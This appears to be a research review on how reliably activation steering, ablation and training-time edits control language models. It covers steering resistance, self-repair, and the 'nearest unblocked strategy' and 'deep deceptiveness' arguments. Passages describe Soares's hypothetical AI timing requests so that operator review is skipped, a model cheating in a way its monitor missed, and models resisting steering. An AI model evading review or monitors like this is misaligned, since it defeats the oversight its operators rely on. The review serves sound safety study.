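- **Reach.** The edit changes the intended behaviour.
- **Reliability.** The change goes the intended way on nearly every input, not only on average.
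- **Scaling.** A stronger edit produces more of the behaviour, by roughly the expected amount.
- **Later correction.** The operator can still undo the edit or change the model again.

Suppose a company uses a steering vector to make its customer-service model more formal. The average reply becomes more formal, but replies to angry customers become more casual, and doubling the vector's strength produces nonsense. Removing the vector immediately restores the original model. The edit passes the tests of reach and later correction but fails the other two. If the company fine-tuned the model on formal replies instead, the formality might be reliable but much harder to remove.

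Some edits fail to change the behavior they target. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on 1,273 medical exam questions. A probe detected a weak but statistically reliable signal of these mistakes in the model's activations. Steering did not correct the mistakes, whether it used directions from contrasting examples or the probe's own direction, even with up to five layers or up to five directions at once. A probe can use anything that tends to accompany a mistake, but steering works only with a direction that later layers use to produce the answer.

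### Steering that works on average

The standard early study of reliability is by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They gave two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a trait and the other did not. For each question, they measured

propensity = score of the trait answer's token − score of the other answer's token

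at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. A negative slope means that steering towards the trait makes the model less likely to choose the trait answer.

Suppose the slopes for three questions are 2, 1 and −1.5. The average is 0.5, so the edit appears to work, although it has the opposite of the intended effect on the third question. Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely between questions in all 40 of their datasets, and that almost half of the questions in several datasets had negative slopes.

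Some of the variation came from the layout of the question. In one dataset the model was easier to steer when the answer showing the trait was option B, and in another when it was option A. This happened even though the researchers had balanced the options in the examples they used to compute the vectors. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

They also tested vectors on prompts other than the ones used to compute them, such as a system prompt that encouraged the trait followed by a user message that discouraged it. Most vectors still worked, though less well on average, and for several traits they failed. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't normally show.

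A developer can partly predict which traits will be hard to steer reliably. Braun found that steering worked more reliably when the activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't overlapped less along the steering direction. Rewriting the prompts used to compute a vector is unlikely to make a difficult trait easier to steer. Seven styles of prompt gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and traits that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others.

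These results come from older models choosing between two options, so the exact rates may not apply to current models writing free text. Still, when any steering result reports only an average, individual effects may differ from it.

### Which behaviours respond

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B's free-text answers towards 50 behaviours. An AI judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The table compares steering with prompting the same model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

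| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think this happens because steering changes a model's general disposition but can't supply facts. Imitating Marie Curie requires knowledge of her life and work, which adding one vector doesn't retrieve. The low score for public figures is the most secure part of this result, because public figures also did worst when the researchers varied the steering strength. The order of the other categories is less certain, because stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits in that second experiment.

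Steering also made the answers much worse. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. The steering averages include every strength the researchers tried, from 1 to 20 at a single layer, so a developer who chose the strength carefully would probably lose less relevance and coherence. In the broader comparison of 23 methods, prompting also generally had smaller side effects.

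Making the edits stronger also worked only up to a point for most behaviours. The trait score rose, peaked and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Computing the vector from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. The distance between the average activations with and without the behaviour did not predict success (the correlation was −0.045). This need not contradict Braun, whose measure took account of overlap between individual activations. These can overlap even when their averages are far apart.

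### Why a small push may do nothing

One reason for uneven scaling is that a model's layers partly correct disturbances. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tracked nearby activations through several layers of models with about 8 billion parameters. The layers brought points around a natural activation closer together, but pulled apart points that lay between two natural activations. The researchers call the regions where points converge "basins", by analogy with a valley, where water from anywhere runs to the same place.

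On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. If the boundary is 3 units away, pushes of 1 and 2 do very little, but a push of 4 changes the answer. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into separate basins, and pushing just one token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed in the intended basin, also worked better than a fixed strength. This reduced the number of non-Chinese tokens by 19% when the model was steered from English to Chinese.

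How much a model corrects an edit depends on the edit's direction and layer. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tolerate small disturbances better in some directions than in others. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. The researchers steered the models' internal estimate of how far along this process was. The models corrected most of a push made in an early layer, and the estimate was almost back to normal by the last layers. They corrected extreme pushes less completely.

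Basins could be compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that each unit of steering adds the same amount to a belief's log-odds, because their formula describes averages over many prompts. If the distance to a basin's boundary differs from prompt to prompt, the average could rise smoothly even though each answer changes suddenly. A developer could then predict how often an edit will work without knowing whether it will work on the next request.

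### Recovering from steering in the middle of an answer

Some models also recover visibly. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started a proper explanation of probability. The steering was still on. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, and measured it as follows:

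1. Ask the model one of 38 questions, such as how to organise a closet.
2. Choose a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated, concrete topic, and add it to every token of the answer.
3. Set the strength for each direction so that first attempts score about 30 out of 100 on average. Weaker steering has little effect, and much stronger steering produces gibberish.
4. Have an AI judge split the answer wherever the model explicitly starts again, and score each attempt.
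5. Count the answers in which the last attempt scores higher than the first.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Directions computed from Wikipedia articles instead of a sparse autoencoder gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on how the researchers found the direction.

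The model might restart because it detects the edit, or because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, the researchers copied the beginnings of steered answers and had the unsteered model continue them. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

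A second control examined why the model stays on topic afterwards. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences might be enough to keep it there. The researchers took 447 recoveries and compared the relevance of text written with steering on:

| What came before the scored text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
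| The model's own failed attempt and correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent relevant text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's wording, which explicitly rejects the wrong topic, or from something inside the model. There is some evidence for an internal contribution. Zeroing 26 sparse autoencoder directions linked to self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while zeroing random directions did not reduce recoveries.

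Developers can easily increase the number of restarts. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on topic if it noticed itself drifting raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made it say more often that it was starting again, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not change. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer the model during this training. Doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

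For an operator, a recovery rate of 3.8% is a small loss of control, and it was measured only for steering that makes the answer obviously irrelevant. Steering towards honesty or caution usually leaves the answer on topic, so the model may have nothing to correct. Nobody has measured the recovery rate for such edits. However, the 3.8% includes only explicit restarts, so it would leave out cases where the model drifted back to the question without saying so.

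### How later layers make up for a missing part

Ablation can also fall short because other parts of the model make up for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much each of the other layers contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

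A later attention layer then contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier suggestion was that models learn to compensate in this way from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would favour networks that can compensate.

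Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between what a head contributes directly and what the model loses without it. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Up to about 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step, in which the model divides its last activation by a number that depends on the activation's length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

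Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much other parts of the model, further along, supported the correct verdict. The contribution of each part was approximately

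contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The constant γ shows how the part responds to the signal, and "own" is what the part contributes without it. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model the part contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which works against the correct verdict. When researchers remove the signal, the part contributes 0.5. It follows the same rule in both cases, and its contribution rises only because the signal's negative effect is gone, though the change can look like compensation for the missing signal.

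Of the 81 parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between. The weights alone partly predicted the size of γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so developers might be able to anticipate some compensation before removing anything. The evidence covers one true-or-false task and parts chosen for their association with words about truth. These studies removed components of the network, so they don't show how much of a concept would return after a developer ablated its direction.

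Neither self-repair nor steering resistance implies that a model intends to resist its operators. Self-repair can result from fixed weights that act the same way whether or not anyone edits the model's internal representations. A model may restart an answer because it has read what it wrote so far and is correcting a mistake, which is what most users would want. Both processes create a practical difficulty because they work against helpful edits as well as harmful ones.

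### Undoing an edit

Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely test reversibility directly, since the answer often seems obvious. It is less obvious when an operator removes an inference-time edit in the middle of a conversation, because the model still reads everything it wrote while steered. In McKenzie and colleagues' first control, which reproduced this situation, the unsteered model explicitly corrected the off-topic text in at most 13.5% of cases, although it may have returned to the topic silently in others. An operator who wants the original behaviour back may therefore have to delete the steered text as well.

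A developer can undo a training-time edit by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this also discards anything useful the model learned in the same training. To change the new model instead, the developer has to find the directions in its representations again, because fine-tuning can move them. A model trained to tolerate steering may also respond less to it.

### The argument that a capable model finds another route

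The difficulties so far require no planning by the model. A more serious worry is that a sufficiently capable model would find a way around any edit that blocks one particular thought or action. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that if an AI judges that action X best achieves its goal and developers penalise X, it will often choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty.

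In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. Developers penalise that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to design a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs, and it plans to pay people to do so. After each correction the AI seems to behave well, until it becomes capable enough to think of the next option. The argument has three conditions:

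- The AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one option leaves the reason for choosing it in place.
- The world offers too many similar options for developers to list.
- Developers can't specify exactly which outcomes they value, so they can't simply forbid all the bad ones.

Selection can produce this pattern without any thought. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume outside it.

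Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) extends the argument from actions to thoughts, which makes it directly relevant to representation editing. Soares imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory and has been trained to drop any thought that leads towards deception. Long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to review them. The AI can't think about avoiding review, but it can notice the delays and treat them as an ordinary obstacle. It translates the problem into an abstract puzzle, a technique that has helped it with many harmless problems, and finds that it should send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. This plan avoids the review, and the AI reaches it without having any thought that the training had blocked.

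Soares argues that deceiving the operators would help this AI achieve its aims, and that general problem-solving skill consists of finding and using facts like this one. Developers can block thoughts that are recognisably about deception with little loss of usefulness, but blocking the habit of looking at a problem from another angle would make the AI much less useful. Soares therefore expects these methods to appear to work on weaker models, and considers this poor evidence that they will work on stronger ones.

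The story is deliberately fanciful. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why the AI's easiest way around the block would be an abstract puzzle rather than something more ordinary. Xu also thought that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalising deception. Soares replied that, as models became more capable, shallow training in honest reporting would fail in a similar way.

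### The reply that training takes the easiest path

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by one of the researchers behind CAFT, gives a reason for more optimism about training-time edits. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, generally finds the solution that is easiest to reach. When there is an acceptable way to do well on the training data, the edit therefore only has to make the bad way harder than the acceptable one. The edit must be very robust if the model can do well only by getting around it.

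Suppose a model can learn to write insecure code either by becoming generally malicious, which takes 100 training steps, or by learning only the coding habit, which takes 150. Ordinary training makes it malicious because that is faster. If an edit blocks the usual way of becoming malicious and the next fastest way takes 400 steps, the model learns only the coding habit, even though it could still have become malicious. If the next fastest way took 120 steps, the model would become malicious despite the edit.

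This reply affects each of Yudkowsky's conditions differently. The first is that the reason for choosing the blocked option remains. In training, that reason is the loss still to be reduced or the reward still to be gained, and if an acceptable solution achieves all of that improvement, there is little pressure to find another. The second, a world full of similar options, provides acceptable alternatives as well as ways around the edit. The third matters less, because developers don't need to describe everything they value. They need training data that a well-behaved model can fit easily and an edit that makes the bad solution harder to learn.

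Earlier results fit this account reasonably well. Probe penalties worked on Fel and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where an honest solution was easy to find. In Ward and colleagues' coding puzzles, penalizing detectable cheating led the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed, much as Yudkowsky would predict. An edit can also work at first and then fail. For example, blocking the gradient along one labelled direction failed on the second pass through the data.

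But these experiments were not designed to compare how difficult the solutions are to learn. Anyone can say afterwards that the solution a model learned was the easiest. To make the account predictive, researchers would have to measure the difficulty beforehand, for example by training separate copies of the model directly towards each solution and counting the training steps each copy needs.

The reply also covers only what a model learns in training. Soares's AI already has aims that deception would serve, and it gets around the block by planning while it works, when no gradient descent is taking place. The easiest-path argument gives no reason to think that such an AI would settle for a worse plan. Soares does allow that developers could avoid the problem by building an AI whose aims really aren't served by deceiving them, or by understanding its thinking well enough to notice whenever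 harmless skills combine into something deceptive. A training-time edit that stops a model from acquiring a bad aim would be an example of the first solution. Soares expects an edit to fail if it suppresses deceptive thoughts but leaves the aim in place.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's page agreed that adding penalties to a badly chosen goal was hopeless, but doubted that sensible developers would build AI that way. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to end up searching for the best option in some form, whatever its design. The two sides most need to settle how far this is true of language models, because the blocked-route argument is much weaker for a model that doesn't persistently pursue a goal.

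### What small models can show about larger ones

Experiments on small models can show that a problem exists and how it arises. If steering has the opposite of its intended effect on half of the inputs in a model with 7 billion parameters, developers have to check for this in larger ones. Small models also make it practical to run control experiments that need many training runs. But they can't show that an edit is safe from a kind of planning beyond their abilities, so a good result on a small model is little evidence for or against Soares's argument.

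Comparing models of different sizes is more informative, but they usually differ in other ways too. McKenzie and colleagues found much more steering resistance in their largest model, and they cite earlier work in which steering was less effective on larger Llama 2 models. But their five models came from two families with different training, and they steered the largest one 41% of the way through its layers and the others at 48 to 62%. They say they can't tell whether size, design or training caused the difference.

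A better test would apply the same edit to models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data, and vary how hard the acceptable solution is to learn. If larger models bypassed the edit even when the acceptable solution was easy to learn, this would support the blocked-route argument. If the edit failed at about the same difficulty at every size, the easiest-path account would look stronger, at least for training.

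There is some evidence that larger models are better at editing models. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models tried to repair a damaged copy of themselves that often failed to finish its answers. Each model had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves, and the 27-billion-parameter model tested its edit and withdrew it. The largest model worked much as a human researcher would, comparing activations from finished and unfinished answers, editing along the direction between them, and reconsidering the direction when a test showed that the edit did harm. A model would need similar skills to find and reverse a developer's edit. But the task was to repair damage, so the experiment doesn't show any inclination to use these skills against developers.
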